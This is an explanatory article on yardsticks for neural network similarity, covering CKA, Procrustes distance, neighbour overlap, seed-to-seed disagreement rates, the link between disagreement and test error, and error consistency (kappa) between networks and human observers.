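# Prediction agreement and error consistency as a yardstick for neural network similarity

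## Comparing networks by their outputs and by their hidden layers

A neural network is a chain of layers of simple numerical operations. Its weights, the adjustable numbers in those operations, start out random, and training tunes them until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) sort measures of how similar two networks are into two groups. Measures of functional similarity test whether the networks give the same answers to the same inputs, while measures of representational similarity compare activity in the hidden layers, which lie between input and output. Researchers have used such measures to study how a network's width and depth affect what it learns, to see what a model update has changed, and to build ensembles, which are groups of networks whose answers are pooled.

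### From an image to an answer

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNets, a family of image classifiers. The 18-layer ResNet is small enough to follow from end to end. He and colleagues trained it on 1.28 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes, and tested it on 50,000 others. The input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Successive layers turn the image into stacks of grids, each with coarser grids, and more of them, than the one before, until the last block produces 512 grids of 7 by 7 numbers. The network then averages each grid to a single number. These 512 numbers are the activations of the final hidden layer.

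What remains is the readout, the last part of the network, which turns the final hidden activations into outputs. It computes 1,000 weighted sums of the 512 activations, adds a constant to each, and so arrives at one score z per class. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

p(c) = exp(z(c)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(1000))]

The network gives each class a positive probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. The full set of probabilities is the network's soft prediction for the image, and the class with the highest probability is its hard prediction. Two networks can make the same hard prediction even when their soft predictions are clearly different. For example, one might give "tabby" 0.51 and "tiger cat" 0.44, while another gives them 0.93 and 0.04.

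Comparing networks requires many inputs. If we run N images through the classifier and record one hidden layer's activations for each image as a row, we get a matrix with N rows and one column for each unit in the layer. This matrix is the network's representation at that layer. For the final hidden layer of the 18-layer ResNet and the 50,000 test images, it is 50,000 by 512. The soft predictions for the same images form a 50,000 by 1,000 matrix. Every layer has a representation, but *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for measures of representational similarity, uses the final hidden layer in all but one of its tests because the predictions derive directly from it.

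### Seeds, unfamiliar inputs and rank correlation

The weights of a neural network start at random values, the training examples arrive in random order, and some recipes use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. The computer generates these random choices from a number called the training seed. Two networks trained identically except for the seed finish with different weights. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks while varying one source of chance at a time. Equally accurate networks in these pools could disagree on individual inputs. Even when they gave the same answer, they could differ in which features mattered most to it, according to attribution methods, which estimate how much each input feature counts towards a prediction.

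The comparison also depends on whether the inputs come from the same source as the training data (in-distribution) or a different one (out-of-distribution). Ding, Denain and Steinhardt used both kinds in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021). Their out-of-distribution inputs included images degraded by noise or altered contrast, and sentence tests built around antonyms or numbers. They point out that networks differing only in random seed make highly correlated predictions on in-distribution inputs, but that changing the seed sometimes has a large effect on out-of-distribution accuracy.

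To find out whether internal similarity goes with similar behaviour, researchers usually score many pairs of networks on both and compute a rank correlation. Spearman's version replaces each score by its place in the ordering and measures how well the two orderings match. With n pairs and no ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Take four pairs of networks whose internal similarity scores are 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and whose hard predictions differ on 10%, 14%, 12% and 30% of inputs. From most to least alike, the ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 on the first score and 1, 3, 2, 4 on the second. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A value of 1 means identical orderings, 0 no monotone trend and −1 reversed orderings. Working with ranks has the advantage that the two scores need no common unit and no straight-line relation.

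### What a representational similarity measure does

A representational similarity measure takes two representations of the same inputs and returns one number. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) explains that the measure can't compare the two matrices entry by entry, because the networks may have layers of different widths and no dimension of one has a counterpart in the other. Unit 17 of one ResNet, for example, has no particular relation to unit 17 of another. Even within a single network, swapping units 17 and 300 along with all their incoming and outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged. A sensible measure therefore has to ignore the order of the units, and its designer has to decide which other differences to ignore.

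Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, is one of the most widely used measures. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing neural networks. It sidesteps the matching of units by comparing inputs with inputs. First subtract each column's mean. Then, within each network separately, compute the dot product between the activations for every pair of inputs, which gives an N by N table of how similar the inputs are to one another in that network. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, each treated as one long list of numbers. For centred representations X and Y the linear version reduces to

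CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating or reflecting either representation leaves it unchanged, and so does multiplying all activations by one constant.

Procrustes alignment works on the representations directly. It rotates (and if need be reflects) one representation until it lies as close as possible to the other, then reports the distance that is left:

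d(X, Y) = min ‖XQ − Y‖ over all rotations and reflections Q

Rotation therefore does not affect the measure, but overall scale does unless one first divides each centred matrix by its norm, as Ding and colleagues do. Klabunde and colleagues included the measure in ReSi with and without this division, and found that the choice substantially affected which properties of the networks it detected.

Nearest-neighbour overlap discards most of the geometry. For each input, it finds the k other inputs with the most similar activations in the first network, does the same in the second, and divides the number of neighbours in both lists by the number in either. The score is the average over all inputs. In ReSi k is 10, so an input with six shared neighbours contributes 6/14, or 0.43. When cosine similarity determines the nearest neighbours, rotation and uniform scaling again have no effect.

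In a toy example, a hidden layer has two units, and four inputs produce the activations (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). We then change the layer and adjust the readout weights so that every output stays the same.

| Change to the hidden layer | CKA | Procrustes distance, after normalising | Overlap of single nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate by 90 degrees | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Triple both units | 1 | 0 | 1 |
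| Triple the second unit only | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0 |

In the last row, the nearest neighbour of (2, 1) is (2, −1) before the stretch. The stretch moves (2, 1) to (2, 3), where its nearest neighbour is (−2, 3). All four inputs change neighbours in this way, so the overlap between the two networks drops to zero even though they behave identically.

A following layer can undo any invertible linear map, including uneven stretching, but Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should not ignore all such maps. If a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, a measure that ignores them all gives the same score to every full-rank representation, which means nearly all representations. This would already happen with 500 images and the 512 units of the small ResNet. They also argue that scale is informative, because networks trained from different starting weights develop similar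 large principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), and because gradient descent, the standard training procedure, is sensitive to scale. These are good reasons for CKA's design, but they depend on a view about which differences matter, and the outputs alone do not determine that.

### Why a yardstick is wanted

Because the measures ignore different things, they can give conflicting results for the same networks. Ding and colleagues compared copies of BERT, a language model, that differed only in training seed. One measure, projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA), finds the weighted combinations of units in the two networks that correlate most strongly. Layer 7 of one copy was further from layer 7 of the other, as measured by PWCCA, than from any other layer of its own network. CKA instead placed the two seventh layers closer to each other than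 to layers 4 or 10.

However, CKA is less sensitive than PWCCA or Procrustes to deliberate damage to a representation. Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest, and noted when each measure showed more change than a new seed would cause. CKA did so only after 97% of the components were deleted, by which point the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the layer had fallen from 80% to 63%, on a task where guessing gives 50%. PWCCA reached that threshold with about 55% of the components deleted and accuracy at 75%, and Procrustes with about 85% deleted and accuracy at 70%.

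A more recent dispute concerns the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which claims that as networks grow, they come to represent the world in the same way, even across images and text. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) estimated what each measure returns by chance by shuffling the rows of one matrix so that inputs no longer correspond. For CKA, the chance score rises with the width of the layers relative to the number of inputs, so wider networks can score as more alike without being more alike. For neighbour overlap, the expected chance score with k neighbours and n inputs is k/(n − 1), or about 0.001 for 10 neighbours among 10,000 inputs. After they corrected for chance and for the practice of reporting only the best-matching pair of layers, most of the convergence disappeared under global measures such as CKA, but a significant part survived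 under neighbour overlap. Whether networks are converging therefore depends on what one counts as similar. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues more generally that a rise in one score does not imply convergence in every aspect of the geometry.

The result can also depend on which data are compared, not only on the measure. Khaous and Wisniewski compared speech models by how well their representations reproduced the acoustic layout of vowels. Changing which vowel categories they included shifted the gap between two kinds of representation by 0.146 on average, while the gap they wanted to measure was 0.0545. They could call some results wrong, rather than merely different, because acoustics gave them a reference independent of the models, which most domains lack.

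Outputs are the nearest general substitute. They come from the networks being compared, so they are not independent in the way vowel acoustics are, but their meaning is fixed in advance. The column for "tabby" holds the probability of "tabby" in every network trained on the same list of classes, regardless of what its hidden layers do, so two such columns can be compared without first rotating, rescaling or matching anything. The tolerance for such changes that hidden layers require would make no sense for outputs. Klabunde and colleagues note in their survey that a measure that ignores the order of columns would treat two networks as equivalent even if one were always certain of one class and the other always certain of a different one.

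Grounding by prediction judges a measure of representational similarity by how well its scores follow differences in the models' outputs. In ReSi, Klabunde and colleagues train ten networks that differ only in seed, score all 45 pairs on both internal similarity and output difference, and report the Spearman correlation between the two. The rationale is that networks with different predictions should also have different representations, although the readout can also cause predictions to differ. Inferring similar representations from similar outputs is weaker still, because different representations can produce the same outputs, as in the last row of the table above. Using outputs as a yardstick therefore depends on separate answers to whether networks with similar representations behave alike and whether the converse holds.

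## Disagreement rate: how often two models give different answers

The simplest measure of functional similarity counts the inputs on which two models make different hard predictions:

d = (number of inputs with different hard predictions) / (number of inputs)

A disagreement rate of 0 means that the models always gave the same answer, and a rate of 1 means that they never did. Researchers who want predictions to stay the same from one training run to the next call this rate churn. Klabunde and colleagues note in their survey that measuring it requires neither correct labels nor access to a model's internals, which helps explain its popularity.

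### The limits that accuracy sets

Two accurate models can't disagree often, because both usually give the correct answer. Suppose their error rates are e1 and e2. They disagree wherever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on at least |e1 − e2| of the inputs. They can only disagree where at least one of them is wrong, which happens on at most e1 + e2 of the inputs. Therefore

|e1 − e2| ≤ d ≤ min(1, e1 + e2)

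If model A misclassifies 100 of 1,000 images and model B misclassifies 200, their disagreement rate must be between 10% and 30%. It is 10% if B makes all of A's mistakes, with the same wrong answers, because the models then differ only on B's other 100 mistakes. It is 30% if they never misclassify the same image, because they then differ on all 300 images that either model gets wrong.

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, derived the rate for models whose errors are unrelated. With C classes and wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong classes, it is

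d = e1(1 − e2) + e2(1 − e1) + e1·e2·(C − 2)/(C − 1)

With ten classes, A is wrong and B is right on 8% of images, and B is wrong and A is right on 18%. Both are wrong on another 2%, and they predict different wrong classes on eight-ninths of those, which adds 1.8%. The total is 27.8%, close to the maximum of 30%. Unrelated mistakes are therefore enough to bring the disagreement rate near its upper limit, so a rate that high doesn't show that two models have learned opposite things.

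Fort and colleagues also calculated the disagreement rate when B is only a noisy copy of A. In this case, a random share of A's answers is replaced with other classes until accuracy drops from 90% to 80%. The copy then disagrees with A on 11.3% of images. The noisy copy and the independent model are idealised cases, so real pairs can disagree more or less than either, though always within the limits of 10% and 30%.

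### Correcting for accuracy

Raw disagreement rates are hard to compare between pairs of different accuracy. A rate of 10% is the maximum for two models with 5% error each, but well below the maximum for two models with 30% error. Fort and colleagues therefore divided the disagreement rate by the error rate of one of the two models. A second correction, which Klabunde and colleagues call min-max-normalised disagreement, places the observed rate on a scale between its lower and upper limits:

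(d − |e1 − e2|) / (min(1, e1 + e2) − |e1 − e2|)

For models with 10% and 20% error and ten classes, the two corrections give the following values.

| How B's mistakes relate to A's | Disagreement | Divided by A's error | Divided by B's error | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B repeats A's mistakes and adds its own | 10% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B is a noisy copy of A | 11.3% | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Mistakes are independent | 27.8% | 2.78 | 1.39 | 0.89 |
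| Mistakes never coincide | 30% | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1 |

Dividing the disagreement rate by one model's error rate gives a different number depending on which model is used. The min-max form is symmetric, but a score of 0 means only that the models agree as much as their accuracies permit. The models in the first row score 0 while differing on a tenth of the images because their accuracies are unequal. Klabunde and colleagues describe a score of 0 as perfect agreement, which can mislead in such cases.

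The min-max score for independent mistakes also changes with accuracy. With ten classes, two models that make unrelated mistakes score 0.94 if each has 10% error and 0.72 if each has 50% error. Neither correction therefore gives chance agreement a fixed score. Error consistency (κ), a measure based on the overlap between two models' errors, is designed to do this.

### Agreement across a whole group

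Researchers often have a pool of models rather than a pair, and the average disagreement rate over pairs can hide how disagreements are spread across inputs. Suppose ten models classify inputs into ten classes. In one pool, each model departs from a common answer on its own separate 5% of inputs. Any two models then disagree on 10% of inputs, and at least one model differs from the others on half of all inputs. In another pool, the models all agree on 90% of inputs and give ten different answers on the rest. Any two models again disagree on 10% of inputs, but only 10% of inputs have any disagreement, rather than half.

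Klabunde and colleagues list measures that separate such cases. Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which any two models in the group conflict, so it is 50% in the first pool and 10% in the second. The stable core is the share on which all models agree, which is 50% in the first pool and 90% in the second. A relaxed version requires only a set proportion of the models to agree. If nine out of ten are enough, the first pool's stable core rises to 100%, because no input has more than one dissenter, while the second pool's stays at 90%. Discrepancy is the largest disagreement rate between any two models. It is 10% for both pools, so it doesn't distinguish them.

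Adding models to a pool can raise ambiguity but never lower it. If the first pool grew to 20 models in the same pattern, every input would have a model that answers differently from the others, even though each pair would still agree on 90% of inputs. Ambiguity figures from pools of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

### How much a new seed changes

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured how often networks trained with the same recipe disagree. They trained 100 networks while varying only one source of randomness at a time, then averaged the disagreement over all pairs. Their main test used a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The networks classified about 90% of the test images correctly. Pairs disagreed on 10.7% of the test images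 when only the starting weights differed, and on 10.6% when only the order of the training data differed. Tiny numerical variations in the graphics-card software alone produced 10.5% disagreement.

They then looked for the smallest change that would have this effect. They picked one first-layer weight at random and changed its starting value by the smallest step a 32-bit number allows. In one run, the altered network's accuracy differed from the unaltered network's by 10 percentage points after three passes through the data. Both were back at about 90% by the end of training, but networks that began with such changes disagreed on 10.6% of test images, about as often as networks with entirely different starting weights. The same change to a linear model, which has no hidden layer, altered none of its test predictions, but adding a single hidden layer brought the instability back.

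Training amplifies any initial difference, however small, until it has its full effect, which explains why the source of randomness made so little difference, at least for these networks. Fort and colleagues found in their own runs that starting weights contributed more than data order, so the two may not matter equally in every training setup.

The rates for other tasks vary widely. The first two columns of figures below come from Summers and Dinneen, and the other two are calculated from the formulas above, assuming that both networks in a pair have the average error.

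| Network and task | Error | Disagreement | Disagreement if errors were independent | Disagreement divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.86% | 0.56% | 1.7% | 0.65 |
| 14-layer ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 10.0% | 10.7% | 18.9% | 1.07 |
| 18-layer ResNet, ImageNet | 28.1% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 0.74 |

Disagreement rises by a factor of 37 from the first row to the last, but its ratio to the error rate stays between 0.65 and 1.07. In each row, disagreement is well below what independent errors would produce, so networks trained with the same recipe share many of their mistakes.

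Summers and Dinneen applied the same procedure to a small recurrent language model trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Pairs of models disagreed on 17.3% to 17.4% of predictions. The paper reported the model's quality as perplexity, a measure based on the probabilities it gives to the correct words, so there is no error rate to divide this figure by. The figure also shouldn't be applied to today's large language models, which are transformers of a very different size and design. Summers and Dinneen left transformers to future work.

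Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) got more reassuring results in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* by drawing maps of decision boundaries, the borders in input space where a network switches from one class to another. Changing the architecture visibly changed the maps. They report on the project's page that repeated runs of one architecture gave strongly similar boundaries, especially in wide networks. They also found high reproducibility in very narrow networks, which had relatively few decision regions.

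Two models can divide the input space in similar ways and still disagree on 10% of inputs, because a small shift in a decision boundary changes the answer for every input it passes over. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) defines the variability of a network's decision boundaries as the expected disagreement between repeated training runs.

Accuracy gives little indication of how often two networks disagree. Fort and colleagues followed a curved path through weight space from one trained network to another, chosen so that the training loss stayed low. Accuracy remained fairly constant along the path, but the predictions gradually changed from the first network's to the second's. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes such networks as distinct solutions separated by high-loss barriers. This holds on the straight line between them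 but not on the curved path, where the predictions change even though the loss stays low.

### Why disagreement comes close to test error

In the CIFAR-10 row of the table, two networks disagree about as often as each one is wrong. Nakkiran and Bansal had reported this pattern in 2020 for networks trained on separate data sets. If both networks have error rate e, their disagreement rate could be anywhere from 0 to 2e, so there is no obvious reason for it to be near e.

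Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that the disagreement rate between two networks approximates their test error even when both learn from the same data. They trained pairs of networks with many different settings on CIFAR-10, on the similar CIFAR-100 with 100 classes, and on SVHN, a collection of house-number images. When the networks in a pair differed only in starting weights or data order, test error was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate. For 18-layer ResNets trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, pairs that differed only in starting weights had an average error of 33.7% and an average disagreement of 30.7%. For pairs trained on separate data, the averages were 34.1% and 35.4%.

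Their explanation is calibration. Imagine a very large pool of networks trained with different seeds, each casting one vote per input. The pool is calibrated if its vote shares match frequencies: among all inputs on which 70% of networks vote for "tabby", 70% are tabbies. For a given input, let q_k be the share of the pool that votes for class k. Two networks drawn at random both choose class k with probability q_k², so they disagree with probability

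1 − Σ q_k²

where the sum runs over all classes. This much needs no assumption about calibration. To find the error, collect all the inputs on which class k receives the same share q_k. If the pool is calibrated, k is the true class for a fraction q_k of them, and on each of those a random network votes for k with probability q_k. Correct answers of "k" thus make up a fraction q_k² of this collection. Adding up the classes and averaging over all inputs gives

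average error = 1 − average of Σ q_k² = average disagreement

For example, suppose that on each of 100 images, 60% of the networks predict "tabby", 30% "tiger cat" and 10% "lynx". Two random networks disagree on any of these images with probability 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54. If the pool is calibrated, 60 of the images show tabbies, 30 tiger cats and 10 lynxes. A random network then correctly classifies 36 + 9 + 1 = 46 of them on average, so its expected error rate is also 54%.

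Error and disagreement are equal over the group of images, but not on each image. The chance of error is 40% on a single tabby and 90% on a single lynx, although the chance of disagreement is 54% on both. In practice, a significant fraction of inputs have more disagreement than error, and another has more error than disagreement. The example fits these data better than a simpler explanation that Nakkiran and Bansal had considered, in which every input is either so easy that all networks get it right or so hard that they all guess. Error and disagreement would then match on each input.

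Real pools are not perfectly calibrated, but Jiang and colleagues proved that the gap between average error and average disagreement can't exceed a particular measure of calibration error. This measure weights the mismatch between vote share and frequency at each level of q by how often that level occurs. For the pool that differed only in starting weights, the calibration error was 0.098 and the gap was 0.030, so the bound held but was loose. They also note that a single pair of networks usually lies close to the average even though a pool of only two is badly calibrated, which their theory doesn't explain.

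On average, two of the ImageNet networks that Summers and Dinneen trained agree on 79.3% of images, while each network is right on only 71.9%. By the theorem of Jiang and colleagues, a pool with these averages can't be calibrated, because its networks share too many mistakes.

### The reply from Kirsch and Gal

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, accepted the mathematics but argued that it explains less than it seems to. The quantity 1 − Σ q_k² is the error the pool would have if its vote shares were the true probabilities, so average disagreement is the pool's predicted error. Assuming calibration means assuming that this prediction is accurate, and the equality of disagreement and test error then follows in a few lines.

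They also objected that using the method to estimate accuracy without labels is circular, because one can trust the estimate only if the pool is calibrated on the new data, and checking that requires labels. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their published version. They suggested that one may be able to assume calibration when new inputs come from the same source as the training data, and reported that the equality held approximately for some changes of source but not for others.

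Kirsch and Gal tested how stable calibration is with 25 wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. They sorted test inputs by disagreement and measured calibration error as they added inputs with more disagreement. Calibration got worse, even on CIFAR-10 test images. It was worse overall on CINIC-10, which adds downscaled ImageNet images of the same ten classes. The theoretical bound is therefore weakest for the inputs with the most disagreement, where an estimate of error would be most useful.

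However, the actual gap between error and disagreement levelled off as they added these inputs, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement. The regularity Jiang and colleagues observed therefore holds despite the criticism, but calibration error does not fully explain it. The circularity matters less when comparing models on labelled test data, because the labels let anyone measure both error and calibration directly.

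### Seed-to-seed disagreement as a yardstick

These results limit how useful the disagreement rate is for grounding by prediction. Among networks that differ only in seed, every pair has the same expected disagreement, which depends on how the recipe's votes are spread. A representational measure can therefore be tested only on how individual pairs deviate from that average. In the experiment with different starting weights, Jiang and colleagues report a spread of 2.2 percentage points around an average of 30.7%. Part of any such spread comes from the choice of test inputs. With 10,000 inputs and a true disagreement rate of 10%, sampling alone gives a standard deviation of 0.3 points. A weak correlation in this setting may mean that the measure is poor or that the pairs' disagreement rates hardly differ.

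Disagreement rates vary more when the networks come from different recipes, but much of that variation comes from differences in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Summers and Dinneen found that pairs of 6-layer ResNets disagreed on 20.1% of test images, pairs of 14-layer ResNets on 10.7% and pairs of 18-layer ResNets on 4.8%. A score that simply increased with the number of layers would put these three groups in the right order without measuring similarity at all. To show that a representational measure detects more than accuracy, one would have to compare pairs with similar error rates or correct the disagreement rate for error.

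Two models can also make many mistakes while rarely disagreeing. Summers and Dinneen averaged the outputs of 20 CIFAR-10 networks and compared the result with the average of another 20. The two ensembles disagreed on only 2.0% of images, yet the reported accuracy gains imply that each was still wrong on 6% to 7%. Averaging had removed most of the variation between seeds but left the mistakes that the networks shared. The disagreement rate counts a shared mistake as agreement, so it can't distinguish two models that are both right from two that make the same mistake.

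## Error consistency: whether two models fail on the same inputs

Error consistency uses the correct answers to mark each model right or wrong on every input, which distinguishes shared mistakes from shared successes. It then measures how much the two sets of marks agree beyond what the models' accuracies alone would produce. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced this analysis to compare neural networks with one another and with people. The formula comes from Cohen's kappa, a statistic that measures agreement between two people who rate the same cases.

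### From overlap to κ

The calculation starts with the observed overlap, which is the share of inputs on which the models are both right or both wrong:

observed = (inputs both get right + inputs both get wrong) / (number of inputs)

Accuracy limits this overlap just as it limits disagreement: two models with 95% accuracy overlap on at least 90% of inputs, even when they never fail on the same one. The next step is therefore to calculate the overlap of two models with the same accuracies, p1 and p2, whose errors are independent. Both are right with probability p1·p2 and both wrong with probability (1 − p1)(1 − p2), so

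expected = p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

Error consistency is the overlap beyond this expectation, divided by the largest excess that a perfect overlap would give:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A κ of zero means the models share as many errors as independent models would. Above zero they share more, and κ reaches 1 if they fail on exactly the same inputs. Below zero, each tends to succeed where the other fails. Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for two systems to share a strategy.

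Models A and B from the previous section misclassify 100 and 200 of 1,000 images. If both are right on 780 images and both are wrong on 80, then A alone is wrong on 20 and B alone on 120. The observed overlap is 0.78 + 0.08 = 0.86, and the expected overlap is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. This gives κ = 0.12/0.26, or about 0.46. Independent models with these accuracies would share only 20 mistakes on average.

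κ does not depend on which wrong answer a model gives. If A labels a tabby "lynx" and B labels it "teapot", the image still adds to the overlap. The disagreement rate in this example could range from 14%, if A and B give the same wrong answer on all 80 shared failures, to 22%, if they never do.

### The ceiling that unequal accuracies set

Because their accuracies differ, A and B must disagree on at least 10% of images. Their overlap is therefore at most 1 − |p1 − p2|, or 0.90, and the highest possible κ is 0.16/0.26, or about 0.62. Even if B repeated every one of A's mistakes, κ would be only about 0.62, so a value below 1 can result from the difference in accuracy alone.

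The ceiling has a simple form in terms of odds. Let o = p/(1 − p) be a model's odds of being right, which are 9 for A and 4 for B. Rearranging the formula for κ gives

highest κ = 2 × (lower odds) / (sum of both odds)

or 8/13 for A and B. There is also a floor. When the accuracies add up to more than 1, the lowest possible κ is −2 divided by the sum of the odds, which is −0.15 for A and B. For two models with 95% accuracy it is only −0.05, so a κ slightly below zero can be the most extreme result available.

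| How B's mistakes relate to A's | Observed overlap | κ |
|---|---|---|
| B repeats A's mistakes and adds its own | 90% | 0.62 |
| B is a noisy copy of A | 89.8% | 0.61 |
| B shares 80 of A's 100 mistakes | 86% | 0.46 |
| Mistakes are independent | 74% | 0 |
| Mistakes never coincide | 70% | −0.15 |

If two models make mistakes independently, their expected κ is about zero whatever their accuracies. Neither correction to the disagreement rate achieved this. The maximum possible κ still depends on the accuracies, however, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that κ corrects for accuracy without being independent of it. In their simulations of independent observers, κ was uncorrelated with the expected overlap, which depends only on accuracy. When observers' errors are related, κ can correlate with the expected overlap in either direction. Grounding by prediction therefore needs the same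 check for accuracy with κ as with the disagreement rate.

### Sixteen networks and ten people

Geirhos and colleagues compared human observers with sixteen networks trained on ImageNet, ranging from the 2012 network AlexNet to ResNets with up to 152 layers. They also tested CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system. It is recurrent, meaning that some of its layers process their own earlier output. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. To get comparable answers from networks with 1,000 classes, the researchers averaged the probabilities of the classes within each category and took the category with the highest average.

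They used four kinds of images. Cue-conflict images have the shape of one object and the surface texture of another, for instance a cat with the texture of a clock, and the shape counts as the correct answer. Edge images are line drawings produced by an edge detector, and silhouettes show an object as a solid black form. Ten people each judged 1,280 cue-conflict images, 160 edge images and 160 silhouettes. For ordinary ImageNet photographs, the researchers had data from only two people. Geirhos and colleagues report these average κ values:

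| Images | Pairs of people | Pairs of networks |
|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Edges | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Silhouettes | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.37 | 0.45 |

Pairs of networks shared more of their errors than pairs of people did on all four kinds of images. Architecture mattered less than one might expect. Networks from the same family had higher κ on average, but the highest single value, 0.79, was between an 18-layer ResNet and a 121-layer DenseNet, whose layers are connected differently.

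Pairs of one network and one person scored much lower. On cue-conflict images, the average κ with people was 0.080 for AlexNet, 0.068 for the 50-layer ResNet and 0.066 for CORnet-S. The κ between CORnet-S and the ResNet was 0.71. CORnet-S had the top score on Brain-Score, a benchmark that rates networks partly by how well their activations predict the firing of neurons in primates. Its errors were still no more human-like than those of the other two networks, so a network can match brains better on an internal measure and still behave like other networks.

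Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did not reliably make more human-like errors. Accuracy had no detectable relation to κ between networks and people on cue-conflict and edge images. More accurate networks had higher κ with people on silhouettes, where accuracy accounted for 25% of the variation, but lower κ on ordinary photographs, where it accounted for 21%. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies.

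### How much of the gap is a gap in accuracy

A NeurIPS reviewer of *Beyond accuracy* (2020) objected that people and networks had vastly different accuracies on these images. An earlier study had designed the cue-conflict images in particular to be easy for people and hard for networks. The reviewer noted that κ between people and networks was lowest where their accuracies differed most.

We can quantify this objection by calculating the ceiling on κ from the accuracies that Geirhos and colleagues list for each person and network. On cue-conflict images, people averaged 78% and the 50-layer ResNet 18%. The highest κ the ResNet could have reached with these ten people is about 0.12 on average, so its actual κ of 0.068 is more than half of the maximum. For pairs of people, whose accuracies are much closer, the average ceiling is about 0.77, and their κ of 0.33 is less than half of that. On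 edge images, where people averaged 87% and the ResNet 14%, the ResNet's ceiling is about 0.05, so a score close to zero was almost inevitable.

On silhouettes, the accuracies were 75% and 54%, which raises the ceiling to about 0.55, and networks and people also had more errors in common on these images. Dividing κ by its ceiling is not a standard correction and has its own problems, but the comparison shows that the low scores on cue-conflict and edge images add little information beyond the difference in accuracy. That difference is a large difference in behaviour, but the low κ can't establish that the networks' few successes fall on unusual images.

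Most of this difficulty disappears with the ordinary photographs, because people and networks both classified about 96% of them correctly. The networks' errors were still less consistent with people's errors than the two people's errors were with each other. This result is the better evidence for Geirhos and colleagues' conclusion, although it rests on a single pair of people and few errors, which makes κ imprecise.

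Another reviewer argued that the comparison was also unfair because people see edges and silhouettes throughout their lives, while the networks had never encountered them in training. Geirhos and colleagues provide some evidence on the role of training, using networks trained to varying degrees on Stylized-ImageNet. This version of ImageNet gives each photograph the texture of a painting, so texture no longer indicates the class. The researchers compared the networks' shape bias, which is the share of shape-based answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture of a cue-conflict image.

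| Shape bias | κ with people on cue-conflict images |
|---|---|
| 20.5% | 0.066 |
| 21.4% | 0.068 |
| 34.7% | 0.098 |
| 81.4% | 0.195 |

Networks that relied more on shape made more human-like errors. But shape is the correct answer on these images, so networks with a higher shape bias tend to be more accurate. The κ of 0.195 exceeds the ceiling of 0.12 for the standard ResNet, so the most shape-biased network must also have been more accurate than the standard ResNet. Training on stylised images may therefore have changed which images are hard for the network, or it may mainly have brought the network's accuracy closer to that of people.

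### More networks and more kinds of distortion

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They tested 52 networks on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches and blurred, noisy or low-contrast pictures. They also collected 85,120 responses from 90 people. They calculated κ separately for each person and each level of distortion before averaging, and left out conditions in which people were right less than 20% of the time.

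By then, the best networks were more accurate than people on most of these sets. A few rows from the results show that accuracy, raw overlap and κ can rank the same networks differently.

| Network | Accuracy | Observed overlap with people | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 82.9% | 76.4% | 0.169 |
| CLIP | 70.8% | 75.8% | 0.281 |
| 50-layer ResNet | 55.9% | 66.5% | 0.208 |
| 50-layer ResNet, strongest adversarial training | 50.1% | 64.9% | 0.240 |
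| AlexNet | 43.4% | 59.7% | 0.165 |

Noisy Student, which learned from 300 million images labeled by another network, had the highest accuracy and the highest raw overlap. But only seven other networks had a lower κ, because two accurate observers overlap a great deal by chance. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match 400 million images with text, had the highest κ. In adversarial training, a network learns from images deliberately altered to mislead it. From the weakest to the strongest version of this training, accuracy on the altered images fell from 54.5% to 50.1%, while κ with people rose from 0.178 to 0.240.

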